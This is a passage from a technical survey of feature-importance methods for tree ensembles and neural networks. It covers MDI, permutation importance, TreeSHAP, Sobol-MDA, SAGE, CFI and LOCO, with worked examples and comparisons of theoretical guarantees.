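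The rule also excludes features that matter only through interactions. When each tree gets a fresh 5% of the features, a feature from an XOR pair appears with its partner in only about 5% of its trees. In the others it behaves like noise, so it beats the probe in at most about 53% of its trees, far below the required 95%. Carrying accepted features forward does not help, because neither member of the pair can be accepted first. The practical rule is much stricter than the theorem, which requires only one tree in which the feature gains something.

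Boruta, a widely used program, instead compares each feature with shuffled copies of the real features. A shuffled copy has the same values as the original but no relationship to the target, so the comparison accounts for the advantage that features with many values have. Altmann and colleagues (2010) shuffle the target many times and grow a new forest each time. This gives every feature its own distribution of scores under chance, and it works with any importance measure.

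Growing that many forests is slow for large tables, so Janitza and colleagues devised a faster test. It uses a version of permutation importance that can be negative when shuffling a feature happens to improve accuracy. They assumed that negative scores come from noise and that chance produces equally large positive scores just as often, so they mirrored the negative scores around zero to estimate the range of noise scores. In their studies, the test controlled false positives and detected relevant features at least about as often as Altmann's method. It needs many noise features to work well, and it can't be applied to ordinary MDI, which is never negative.

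Oh (2026), in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, avoids a threshold by adding features one at a time until the set reaches a chosen size. Out-of-bag rows are those left out of a tree's random sample, so they can test its predictions. If p is the out-of-bag probability that the forest gives to a row's true class, the score of a candidate feature is

average over rows of max(0, p with the feature − p without it).

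Counting only the increases makes the score less noisy, removing about two-thirds of the variance due to chance for a row that the feature does not affect. But it also ignores the real harm a feature does when it lowers p. A feature that raises p by 0.10 for 30% of rows and lowers it by 0.10 for the rest scores 0.030, more than the 0.020 of a feature that raises p by 0.02 for every row.

Oh tested the criterion on 2,000 rows with 50 features, 10 of which were informative, and selected 10 features each time. With equally common classes, it found all 10. When one class was 20 times as common as the other, it found 9.4 on average, missing 6%. A criterion that also counted decreases missed 4% with equally common classes and 22% with the imbalanced ones.

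Oh's second test had 1,500 rows and 30 features, including an XOR pair. None of the criteria found the pair in more than one of five folds, because neither feature improves predictions until the other has been selected. Five folds are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely but enough to show that the method is unreliable for XOR. Oh also compared the new criterion with Boruta on 26 real datasets. Features selected by the new criterion gave more accurate predictions on average, while Boruta's selections changed less between folds. Neither method's miss rate can be calculated from this comparison, because the relevant features in those datasets are unknown.

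### Comparing the simulations with the proofs

None of these simulations contradicts the theorem on strongly relevant features, which guarantees only that their scores are positive. The genetic studies count a feature as missed if it ranks low, but a SNP that ranks 50th out of 1,000 can still have a positive score.

Simulations can give answers where the proofs are uninformative. The upper bound on the share of paths that use either member of an XOR pair applies to fair bits, but with 500 rows and six features it is greater than 1, so it excludes no possible share. Blum and colleagues found a large error in a problem of that size. Simulations can also include correlated features and the settings of real programs, and can show whether a loss is large enough to matter.

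However, a simulation covers only the distributions and sample sizes that its designer chose. A small change can reverse the conclusion, as happened when the interacting SNPs in the study by Wright and colleagues also had modest individual effects. A simulation also cannot establish that a score is exactly zero or that more data will never help. If a method fails to detect a feature in 100 simulated datasets, its true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%. The proofs can settle such questions for a whole class of distributions and show why a method fails.

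## Whether split scores show what a fitted tree model relies on

MDI scores can also mislead analysts, who often use them to judge what a fitted model relies on. MDI measures how much each split improved the fit during training, whereas reliance is about how the finished model's output changes when its inputs change.

The tree tabulated earlier for the noisy-parity example shows how much split scores can differ from what a fitted model relies on. It splits on X3, then X1, then X2, and each of its eight leaves predicts X1 XOR X2. The later splits correct every error left by the first, so both branches below the root compute the same function. Changing X3 therefore never changes the output, while changing X1 always does, but X3 has the highest MDI (0.531) and X1 has an MDI of zero.

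### How a feature the model uses can score zero

The splits on X1 have zero gain, but they determine how the informative splits on X2 below them affect the prediction. When X2 = 1, the tree predicts 1 if X1 = 0 and 0 if X1 = 1.

A tree's output can depend only on features that the tree splits on. A feature the model uses can therefore score zero only if every split on it, in every tree, had a gain of exactly zero. XGBoost and LightGBM never make such splits, so in their models a total gain of zero means that the output does not depend on the feature. Scikit-learn allows them. Gains of exactly zero are rare in random samples of rows, but a feature the model uses can still score close to zero. In the earlier XOR example where X2 equals 1 in 49% of rows, X1 scores 0.0003 bits although the output changes whenever X1 does.

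In the idealised forest, if every combination of feature values can occur, every feature the model uses has a positive score. Each leaf of a fully grown tree then gives the true class probabilities for one combination, so the output depends on exactly the strongly relevant features, and the theorem on strongly relevant features guarantees that these have positive scores. However, a positive score does not show that the model uses a feature. The same forest's output does not depend on X3, yet X3 ranks first at every K.

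### Credit for memorised noise

Suppose Y is random noise with variance 1, unrelated to any feature, and a tree grows until each leaf holds one row. The variance falls from about 1 at the root to 0 in the leaves, so the MDI scores add up to about 1, as they would if the features determined Y. For a new row, the tree predicts the Y value of some training row, so its expected squared error is 2, twice that of always predicting the mean.

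The output of this tree depends on the features, because changing one can move a row to a different leaf. But the scores measure how well the tree fits its training rows, and that fit doesn't help it predict new ones. Features with many values tend to get the highest scores. In a forest, averaging the trees' predictions cancels much of the memorised noise, but averaging their MDI scores doesn't, because none of those scores are negative.

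### Two trees for fever and cough

A feature's gain can also fall when a model comes to depend on it more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with two small trees that predict a risk score from two symptoms:

| Fever | Cough | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
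| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

Tree B gives the same output as tree A, plus 10 points whenever there is a cough. Tree A splits on Fever first, and tree B splits on Cough first. The gain calculation assumes that each leaf holds a quarter of the rows and that the predictions are exactly right, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) state in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, an earlier version of the work.

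In tree A, the variance at the root is 1,200. Splitting on Fever gives children with means of 0 and 40, which lowers the variance by 400. Cough then separates 0 from 80 among the rows with a fever. This removes a variance of 1,600 from half of the rows, so it lowers the overall variance by 800. In tree B, the root variance is 1,425. Splitting on Cough gives means of 0 and 50, a decrease of 625. Fever then separates 10 from 90 among the rows with a cough, a decrease of 800. Cough's gain is therefore lower in tree B than in tree A, and it ranks below Fever in tree B even though it has the larger effect on that tree's output.

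TreeSHAP, the method that Lundberg and colleagues propose instead, calculates Shapley values for a single prediction. It starts from the model's mean output, reveals the features one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. For a patient with both symptoms, tree A's expected output goes from 20 to 40 to 80 in either order, so each symptom gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30. Tree B's expected output goes from 25 to 50 to 90 if Cough comes first, and from 25 to 45 to 90 if Fever comes first, so Cough gets (25 + 45)/2 = 35 and Fever gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30.

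The table adds two measures. Saabas's method, an older way to explain single predictions, credits each split on the patient's path with the change in the mean prediction. Permutation importance here is the rise in squared error.

| Measure | Fever, tree A | Cough, tree A | Fever, tree B | Cough, tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Saabas, both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
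| TreeSHAP, both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| TreeSHAP, average size over all rows | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

The fall in gain depends on the order of splits in tree A, which is arbitrary because the two features tie at the root. A forest that broke this tie at random would give each feature an average gain of 600, and the gain for Cough would then rise slightly, to 625.

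But random tie-breaking does not solve the general problem. Sutera and colleagues give an example without ties, in which two targets depend on the same two features and K = 2. X1 carries more information about the first target than about the second, both alone (0.091 bits against 0.002) and when X2 is known (0.269 against 0.243). Yet its MDI is 0.091 for the first target and 0.243 for the second, because the trees for the first target split on X1 at the root, where it gains less than it would after a split on X2.

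### TreeSHAP

To find the expected output when only some features are known, TreeSHAP follows the row down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes the row's branch. At any other split, it takes both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows. Repeating this for every subset of features would be too slow, so the algorithm keeps track of all subsets at once, grouped by size. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP takes 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10.

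These weights are correct only if the features are independent. When they are not, the result depends on how the tree is arranged as well as on what it computes. Take the noisy-parity row with X1 = 0, X2 = 1 and X3 = 1, for which the prediction is 1 and the mean prediction is 0.5. Every line in this table explains the same function, X1 XOR X2:

| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, splits in the order X3, X1, X2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
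| TreeSHAP, splits in the order X3, X2, X1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Shapley values with exact conditional expectations | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Shapley values with unknown features drawn independently of the known ones | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Lundberg and colleagues argue for Shapley values because they are consistent, meaning that a feature's score never falls when its effect on the model grows. In the first two lines, X1's score falls from 0.25 to 0.05 although its effect has not changed. Filom and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, construct two trees that compute the same function and have almost the same impurity, but TreeSHAP ranks their features differently. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which a feature's score is positive for one tree and negative for another with identical predictions.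 Filom and colleagues note that the version in the last line depends only on the function. It is also the only one of the four that gives X3 no credit.

TreeSHAP never gives a nonzero score to a feature that the trees do not split on, but for a single row it can give a score of zero to a feature that the model uses. Suppose a tree predicts 0 for patients with neither of two symptoms, 6 for those with only the first, 4 for those with only the second and 2 for those with both, and that all four cases are equally common. For a patient with both, revealing the first symptom before the second raises the expected output from 3 to 4, while revealing it after the second lowers the output from 3 to 2. These changes average to zero, so the first symptom's score is zero, even though the prediction would double to 4 without it. For a patient with only the first symptom, its score is 2, so averaging absolute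 scores over many rows would reveal the dependence.

### What permutation importance converges to

Permutation importance comes closer to measuring reliance because it tests the finished forest. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) found three versions in four popular packages. Scikit-learn shuffles a column of a separate test set and measures the whole forest's error. Breiman's original version measures each tree's error on its own out-of-bag rows and averages the results. A third version uses out-of-bag rows but measures the error of the forest's combined prediction.

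Let m(X) be the mean of Y given all the features. For forests whose predictions converge to m, Bénard and colleagues prove that the first two versions converge to A + B + C and the third to A + C, where:

- A is the average variance of m(X) that remains when all the other features are known. It is the explained variance that a model would lose without the feature.
- B is the same quantity if the feature is drawn independently of the others.
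- C measures how far shuffling the feature shifts the average of m(X) for given values of the others. It is zero if the features are independent, grows with their dependence, and has no clear interpretation.

They assume, among other things, that m is continuous and that the features can take any combination of values between 0 and 1. All three limits are then positive if m depends on the feature and zero if it does not, so permutation importance in the limit distinguishes exactly the features that affect the mean of Y.

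The ranking can still be badly wrong. In one test, Bénard and colleagues used five normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2 and 0.6 between X4 and X5. The mean of Y is 1.5·X1·X2 when X3 is positive and X4·X5 when X3 is negative. The total Sobol index in the table is A divided by the variance of Y. The other columns show Breiman's version and the repair described below on the same scale, using simulated values from forests of 300 trees grown on 3,000 rows.

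| Feature | Total Sobol index | Permutation, limit | Permutation, simulated | Sobol-MDA, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| X4 and X5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.08 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

X1 and X2 have the highest limit, even though they are the easiest to do without because each nearly determines the other. Shuffling X1 creates combinations of X1 and X2 that rarely occur in the data. The simulated scores are well below the limit because the forest has little training data for those combinations.

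The result also requires the forest to learn m, which greedy trees may not do. For Y = Z + (X1 XOR X2) with K = 3, the trees never split on X1 or X2, so shuffling either feature does not change the predictions. Each feature's score of zero is correct for the model but does not measure the feature's relevance in the data.

Permutation importance can also miss a feature that a model uses, if that use doesn't affect accuracy. In the tree that memorised noise, shuffling a feature replaces one irrelevant prediction with another. The expected error stays at 2, so the score is zero on average.

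### The Sobol-MDA

Bénard and colleagues' fix, the Sobol-MDA, estimates the total Sobol index without refitting the forest. To score X1, the algorithm sends every row down both branches wherever a tree splits on X1, so a row may reach several leaves. It then predicts each row's Y as the mean of Y over the training rows that reach exactly the same leaves. The score is the resulting rise in out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of Y.

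If the splits on X1 in the noisy-parity tree are ignored, a row with X2 = 0 and X3 = 0 shares its leaves with all the training rows that have those two values, and Y is 1 in 10% of them. The expected squared error rises from 0 to 0.09. Dividing by Y's variance of 0.25 gives X1 a score of 0.36, and X2 gets the same score. Ignoring the split on X3 changes no prediction, so X3 scores zero. The method therefore separates the strongly relevant features from X3, which MDI does not do at any K.

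Bénard and colleagues prove that the score converges to the total Sobol index, which is positive for every feature that m depends on when the others are known. The guarantee is similar to the theorem for MDI, but applies to continuous features. The proof requires the forest to split occasionally on a randomly chosen feature, so that every feature gets used, and each split to leave a minimum share of the rows on each side. The number of leaves must also stay below the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows used to grow a tree. With a million rows, that is fewer than 20 leaves, so the proof covers much smaller trees than forests normally use.

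In a harder test, Bénard and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with 200 features in five groups, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and one relevant feature per group. The Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant features highest in 90% of runs. The out-of-bag version based on the whole forest did so in 33%, and Breiman's version never did. But the Sobol-MDA doesn't measure reliance either, because two strongly correlated features both get low scores even if the forest splits on them often. The forest could predict nearly as well without either one alone.

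### Local MDI

Sutera and colleagues also define a local MDI for single rows. To compute it for a feature X, they follow the row down each tree and, at every split on X, add the change in impurity from the node to the child that the row enters. Averaging local MDI over the training rows gives the ordinary MDI. In an idealised forest, a strongly relevant feature therefore has a positive local MDI for at least some rows, whatever the value of K.

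For a particular row, the score can be negative or zero even if the feature matters. Suppose Y is 1 in 25% of rows, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If a split sends a row to a child where the classes are equally common, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the local score is −0.19. If Y is 1 in 75% of the child's rows, the entropy is still 0.81 bits and the score is zero, although the predicted class has changed. TreeSHAP would reflect this change because it divides up the prediction rather than the uncertainty.

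In practice the two methods often agree. Sutera and colleagues compared them on six datasets, using forests of 1,000 totally randomized trees, and found average correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. As K increased on the seven-segment display, TreeSHAP scores also shifted towards the same two segments. Masking changes which features the forest uses, so explaining the forest's predictions with a different method does not remove the effect of masking.

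### A recovery guarantee for single predictions

In *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, first released in December 2025, Vuk, Ihlo and Behr prove a guarantee for individual rows. They assume the mean of Y is a constant plus a weighted sum of terms. Each term equals 1 if all its threshold conditions hold, such as X1 ≤ 0.3 and X2 ≤ 0.6, and 0 otherwise. A term with several conditions counts as important for a row only if the row meets all of them, while a term with one condition always counts, with a sign that shows which side of the threshold the row is on.

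Their method, LocalLSSFind, records the features on the row's path through each tree and the direction taken at each split. It ignores splits whose gain is below a small threshold, and counts only the first split on each feature. It then keeps the combinations that are common both on the row's paths and on random paths through the forest. As the number of rows grows, the probability that it returns exactly the row's important combinations approaches 1.

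The proof assumes that the features are independent and uniform, that Y is bounded, and that a fixed number of features are relevant, each in only one term. It also assumes that the trees grow ever deeper, have balanced splits, use all the rows, and choose each split from a fixed share of the features. The one-term assumption excludes XOR, which requires terms that share features. Under these assumptions, every feature in a term has an effect of its own until one of the term's conditions fails, so a greedy tree can find it.

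The definition of importance also excludes some features that the output depends on. Suppose Y has a single term with the conditions X1 ≤ 0.5 and X2 ≤ 0.5, and a row has X1 = 0.2 and X2 = 0.8. Lowering X2 to 0.4 would change the mean of Y, but the term is currently 0, so the correct result under the theorem is an empty list.

Vuk and colleagues tested the method on 20 features with forests of 500 trees. The table covers the case where Y had two terms and the noise had the same variance as the signal. It shows how often the method's ten highest-ranked combinations included every combination important for a row. The test did not require correct signs from TreeSHAP's interaction scores.

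| Conditions per term | LocalLSSFind, 1,000 rows | LocalLSSFind, 10,000 rows | TreeSHAP, 1,000 rows | TreeSHAP, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With 1,000 rows and four conditions per term, the method usually fails because few training rows share a long path with the row in question. The simulated data meet the theorem's assumptions, except that Y is unbounded because the noise is normally distributed. TreeSHAP's rates are low partly because the test defines importance in a way TreeSHAP was not designed for. TreeSHAP divides a prediction among the features, and a term that is 0 for a row can still greatly affect how far that row's prediction lies from the average.

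## Global importance measures that extend the guarantee to neural networks

MDI is defined only for trees, because it adds up the gains from splits. A comparable guarantee for neural networks requires a score that depends only on the data and the model's predictions. One such score equals the MDI of an idealised forest at K = 1.

### Random trees and Shapley values

Let v(S) be the value that a set of features S produces together. The Shapley value of X is the rise in v when X is added, averaged over all p! orders of adding the features:

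φ(X) = Σ_S [k!(p − k − 1)!/p!] · [v(S ∪ X) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of other features and k is the size of S. The first factor is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before X.

Sutera and colleagues take v(S) to be I(S; Y), the information that the features in S jointly carry about the target. Adding X to S then raises v by I(X; Y | S). The factor k!(p − k − 1)!/p! equals 1/(C(p,k)·(p − k)), the weight in the formula by Louppe and colleagues for K = 1. The two formulas are therefore identical, and the MDI of a feature in an idealised forest of totally randomized trees is its Shapley value. They match because each path splits on the features in a random order, and each feature's credit is the information it adds to those above it.

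Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule with three properties: the scores add up to the value of all the features together, interchangeable features get equal scores, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution to every set stays the same or rises. When K exceeds 1, MDI keeps only the first.

### The same scores from a network

SAGE, which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies Shapley values to a model's predictive performance. For a model f and a loss L, its conditional version sets

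v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S)],

where f_S is the model's average output given the features in S, with the others drawn from their distribution given S, and f_∅ is the average output with no features known.

When the loss is cross-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives the true class, an optimal model outputs the true class probabilities given all the features. Averaging these over the unknown features gives the true probabilities given S alone, and their expected cross-entropy is H(Y | S). So v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S) = I(S; Y), the same function that Sutera and colleagues used for trees.

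Conditional SAGE thus gives features the same scores for a loss-optimal network as for an idealised forest at K = 1, so the guarantee also holds for the network. The set of all other features has weight 1/p in the sum, and no term is negative, so a strongly relevant feature scores at least I(X; Y | V without X)/p. The argument requires only that the network be loss-optimal, so it does not depend on depth, stopping rules or ties, and the features can be continuous.

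The weaknesses of the K = 1 scores remain. For a network that computes X1 XOR X2 in the noisy-parity example, X1 and X2 score 0.323 bits each, while X3 scores 0.354 bits even though the network ignores it.

Conditional SAGE also takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs all 2^p sets of features and, for each set, the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. The software package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores from a limited number of random orders. It also offers marginal SAGE, a version that takes less computation and draws the missing features without regard to the known ones.

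### CFI and LOCO

Two other measures ask only what X adds to all the other features, which is the question that defines strong relevance. Conditional feature importance (CFI) keeps the model fixed and replaces X with a new draw X̃ from its distribution given the others:

CFI(X) = E[L(Y, f(X̃, others))] − E[L(Y, f(X, others))].

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a second model f₋ without X:

LOCO(X) = E[L(Y, f₋(others))] − E[L(Y, f(X, others))].

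A third option is to use only the last term of the SAGE sum, v(V) − v(V without X), known as the surplus. For a model that is optimal for cross-entropy, LOCO and the surplus both equal I(X; Y | V without X).

The next table shows these measures for two networks on the noisy-parity data. One outputs X1 XOR X2, and the other outputs the probability of Y = 1 given X3 alone. The loss is squared error because the first network outputs only 0 or 1, so its cross-entropy would be infinite whenever a redrawn feature changed its answer.

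| Measure | XOR network: X1 and X2 (each) | XOR network: X3 | X3 network: X1 and X2 (each) | X3 network: X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| CFI | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surplus | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | −0.058 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.072 | 0.107 | 0.036 | 0.087 |

For the XOR network, CFI and the surplus give nonzero scores to exactly the strongly relevant features. However, the other network shows that neither CFI nor conditional SAGE reliably identifies the features a network uses. CFI is zero for every feature, including X3, the one this network uses, because X1 and X2 determine the distribution of X3 and a redrawn X3 predicts Y as well as the original. Conditional SAGE gives X1 and X2 positive scores because together they predict the network's output, even though the network does not use them.

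### What a score implies

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows what an analyst can conclude from a zero or nonzero score. The table restates its results in terms of relevance. "Optimal" means optimal for the named loss, and LOCI (leave-one-covariate-in) compares a model trained on X alone with a constant prediction.

| Measure | A nonzero score implies that X is | Conditions | A zero score implies that X is | Conditions |
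|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | strongly relevant | none | not strongly relevant | optimal for cross-entropy |
| LOCO | strongly relevant | both models optimal for cross-entropy or squared loss | not strongly relevant | both models optimal for cross-entropy |
| Surplus | strongly relevant | optimal for cross-entropy or squared loss | not strongly relevant | optimal for cross-entropy |
| Conditional SAGE | relevant, strongly or weakly | optimal for cross-entropy or squared loss | irrelevant | optimal for cross-entropy |
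| LOCI | informative on its own | optimal for cross-entropy or squared loss | uninformative on its own | optimal for cross-entropy |
| Permutation importance | informative on its own | X independent of the other features given Y | uninformative on its own | optimal for cross-entropy; X independent of the other features, both overall and given Y |

A nonzero CFI shows that a feature X is strongly relevant, whatever the model. If X is not strongly relevant, it is independent of Y given the other features. Replacing X with the redrawn X̃ then leaves the joint distribution with Y and the other features unchanged, so any model's expected loss stays the same and CFI is zero. LOCO can be nonzero even when X is not strongly relevant, because it compares two trained models and one may simply have trained better.

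If X is strongly relevant, its CFI, LOCO, surplus and conditional SAGE scores are all nonzero for models that are optimal for cross-entropy. This guarantee is the contrapositive of the "zero score" column.

### Strongly relevant features that still score zero

No trained network is exactly optimal, but the argument tolerates some error. Suppose that a network's expected cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value, H(Y | V), by ε. Once X has been redrawn, the network's inputs carry no more information about Y than the other features do, so its loss is at least H(Y | V without X). Subtracting the original loss gives

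CFI(X) ≥ I(X; Y | V without X) − ε.

The same bound holds for LOCO and the surplus. A strongly relevant feature therefore has a positive score whenever the network's excess loss is smaller than the information that only this feature supplies. In the noisy-parity example, X1 supplies 0.469 bits of such information. If the data also contain a copy of X1 with 1% of its values flipped, this falls to 0.056 bits, and the network has to be much closer to optimal for the guarantee to apply.

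With a larger excess loss, the score can be zero. The network that repeats X3 has an excess loss of exactly 0.469 bits, and its CFI for X1 is zero. A network's excess loss depends on its training method and the amount of data. On real data, an analyst can measure a network's loss but not ε, because H(Y | V) is unknown.

Importance measures can miss a strongly relevant feature even when the network is optimal, if the loss is squared error. Such a network predicts the mean of Y given the features, so a feature that changes only the spread of Y, like the one that regression trees miss, scores zero on every measure in the table. Two-class targets do not have this problem, for networks or for trees. For a numerical target, such a feature can also get a nonzero score if the network predicts both the mean and the spread and uses a likelihood as its loss.

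Other scores are positive but easy to mistake for zero. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with

Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 + noise,

where X3 and X5 are independent with variance 1, and X4 equals X3 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They describe X5 as the only feature associated with Y given all the others, and report that CFI, LOCO and the surplus correctly identify it. By their own definition X4 qualifies too, because Y depends on X4 itself and X3 is only an approximation to it. For a loss-optimal model, the LOCO score is 0.02 for X4 and 2.01 for X5. On a chart scaled to the largest score, X4 has a bar 1% as long as X5's.

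### The minimal axiom

The theorem on forests is one-sided, because weakly relevant features can also have positive scores. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes a two-sided requirement called the minimal axiom. Under this axiom, a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is independent of Y given all the other features, so the features with nonzero scores are exactly the strongly relevant ones.

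They apply the axiom to the best possible predictor, not to a trained model, and treat training error as an estimation problem. They also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and that Y is either a function of the features plus independent noise or a two-class label. The noise assumption rules out features that affect only the spread of Y. They defend it by arguing that a model that predicts only the mean cannot reveal such features anyway.

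Under these assumptions, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Zero for every feature that is not strongly relevant | Nonzero for every strongly relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| CFI, LOCO and the surplus | yes | yes |
| Permutation importance | yes | yes |
| Marginal SAGE | yes | no |
| Conditional SAGE | no | yes |
| MDI in an idealised forest | no | yes |
| LOCI | no | no |

The entry for marginal SAGE differs from that of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who list it as meeting the axiom. Their proof shows only that features which are not strongly relevant score zero, but a strongly relevant feature can also score zero. For example, let X1 and X2 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, let Y = 2·X2 − X1, and let the loss be squared error. If X1 is revealed first, marginal SAGE predicts −X1, which raises the error from 3 to 4. If X1 is revealed second, the error falls from 1 to 0.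 The two changes cancel, so X1 scores zero even though Y cannot be predicted exactly without it. They also approve the marginal value of a single feature, v({X}), as a measure, but it is zero for both members of an XOR pair.

Conditional SAGE fails the axiom in the other direction. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.6, and a target proportional to the first. The second feature adds nothing once the first is known, yet it gets 18% of the total credit under squared loss. They argue that such scores produce false discoveries when scientists use them to select features.

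Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to find every gene related to a disease has a reason to prefer conditional SAGE, because CFI, LOCO and the surplus are zero for two features that are exact copies of each other, and usually close to zero for near-copies. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the right way to treat correlated features may depend on the application. In a model of house prices, for example, the number of rooms overlaps with the floor area. An analyst interested in unique contributions would discount both, while one looking for useful predictors would not.

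### The total Sobol index

With squared loss, CFI, LOCO and the surplus all estimate one quantity, the total Sobol index that Bénard and colleagues used to repair permutation importance in forests. Write m for the mean of Y given all the features and m₋ for the mean given all except X. Before division by the variance of Y, the index equals each of the following:

- E[Var(m | others)], the variation in the best prediction that remains when the other features are known
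- E[(m − m₋)²], the average squared difference between the best predictions with and without X
- E[(Y − m₋)²] − E[(Y − m)²], which is LOCO
- E[(Y − E[m | others])²] − E[(Y − m)²], which is the surplus
- ½·(E[(Y − m(X̃, others))²] − E[(Y − m)²]), which is half of CFI
- Var(Y)·(R² − R²₋), where R² and R²₋ are the shares of variance explained with and without X.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues begin their list with E[Var(Y | others)], which is correct only if Y has no noise, because it includes the noise in the importance of X.

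The CFI formula has a factor of ½ because X and X̃ are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. In the noisy-parity example, the best prediction without X1 has a squared error of 0.09. A redrawn X1 differs from the original in 18% of rows, and each of those rows adds an error of 1, so CFI is 0.18.

These identities weaken the case for the usual practice of sorting measures by whether they refit, perturb or average the model. Measures with the same target can still give different estimates. On a dataset of daily bicycle rentals, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that LOCO varied much more between runs than CFI or the surplus, because refitting adds the randomness of a second round of training. CFI also has the advantage that, when X is not strongly relevant, its score goes to zero if either the predictive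 model or the model used to redraw X is accurate.

The index falls when features are correlated. For a linear model in which X has coefficient β, the index is β² times the variance of X that the other features don't explain. A correlation of 0.99 between two features reduces the index to 2% of its uncorrelated value. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect correlation distortion and propose dividing the index by the unexplained variance. This recovers β², but the result is hard to estimate when little unexplained variance remains.

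### The dispute over permutation importance

Ewald and colleagues hold that permutation importance concerns the association between a feature, considered alone, and the target, and is unsuitable for showing what the feature adds to the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that it identifies the strongly relevant features.

Ewald and colleagues rely partly on a case where X1 is unrelated to Y, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model outputs X1 − X2. The output is always 0, which is the best possible prediction if Y has a mean of 0. Shuffling X1 breaks the match between the copies. If all three variables have variance 1, this raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so X1 has an importance of 2 even though it is irrelevant.

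Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the best predictor does not need X1. The best prediction depends on a feature exactly when that feature is strongly relevant, so shuffling increases the loss for strongly relevant features and changes nothing for the rest. In their XOR example, permutation importance is positive although neither feature alone is associated with Y. In another example, a feature is merely correlated with a true cause, and its importance is zero despite its association with Y. They also prove that the conditions Ewald and colleagues place on a zero score already imply that the feature adds nothing to the others. They regard the X1 − X2 case as a failure of estimation made possible by exact copies, which their assumptions exclude.

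The two groups are describing different kinds of importance. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and to the process that generated the data. Given their assumptions, Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right about importance to the data-generating process, and their conclusion agrees with the limit that Bénard and colleagues derived for forests. An analyst with a trained network, however, is dealing with a feature's importance to that fitted model.

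Near-copies of a feature are enough to cause the problem in a trained network. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, X2 equalled X1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, neither was related to Y, and the fitted linear model contained the terms 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2. These terms add only about 0.0000001 to the model's squared error, far too little for training to remove them reliably, whereas shuffling X1 adds 0.26. The model is almost optimal, but its permutation importance for X1 is badly wrong. CFI for X1 is zero in expectation because, whatever the model, only strongly relevant features can have a nonzero value.

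Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested how often this matters by training more than ten types of model on simulated data with correlations of up to 0.9 between features. Permutation importance was negligible for almost all irrelevant features. The exceptions occurred in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, where some irrelevant features had small positive scores when correlations were high, though these were much smaller than the scores of relevant features.

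### Averaging models before scoring

Two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights can predict equally well yet give a feature different importance scores. One remedy is to score each network and average the scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that for LOCO and SAGE it is usually better to average the networks' predictions, then score the combined model.

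Their analysis starts from the error in an estimated LOCO score:

estimated LOCO − true LOCO = ε₋ − ε + sampling error,

where ε and ε₋ are the excess losses of the models with and without X, and the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n. If the full model has trained worse than the reduced one, a strongly relevant feature can get a score of zero or less. Averaging the scores of many networks leaves the average excess losses unchanged. Averaging their predictions reduces both, because errors that differ between networks partly cancel.

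For squared loss and B networks whose outputs have a correlation of ρ, the error shrinks by a factor of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

apart from sampling error. With ten networks and a correlation of 0.5, the remaining error is 55% of the original. The formula treats the full and reduced models as equally biased, since averaging cancels only the errors that vary from network to network.

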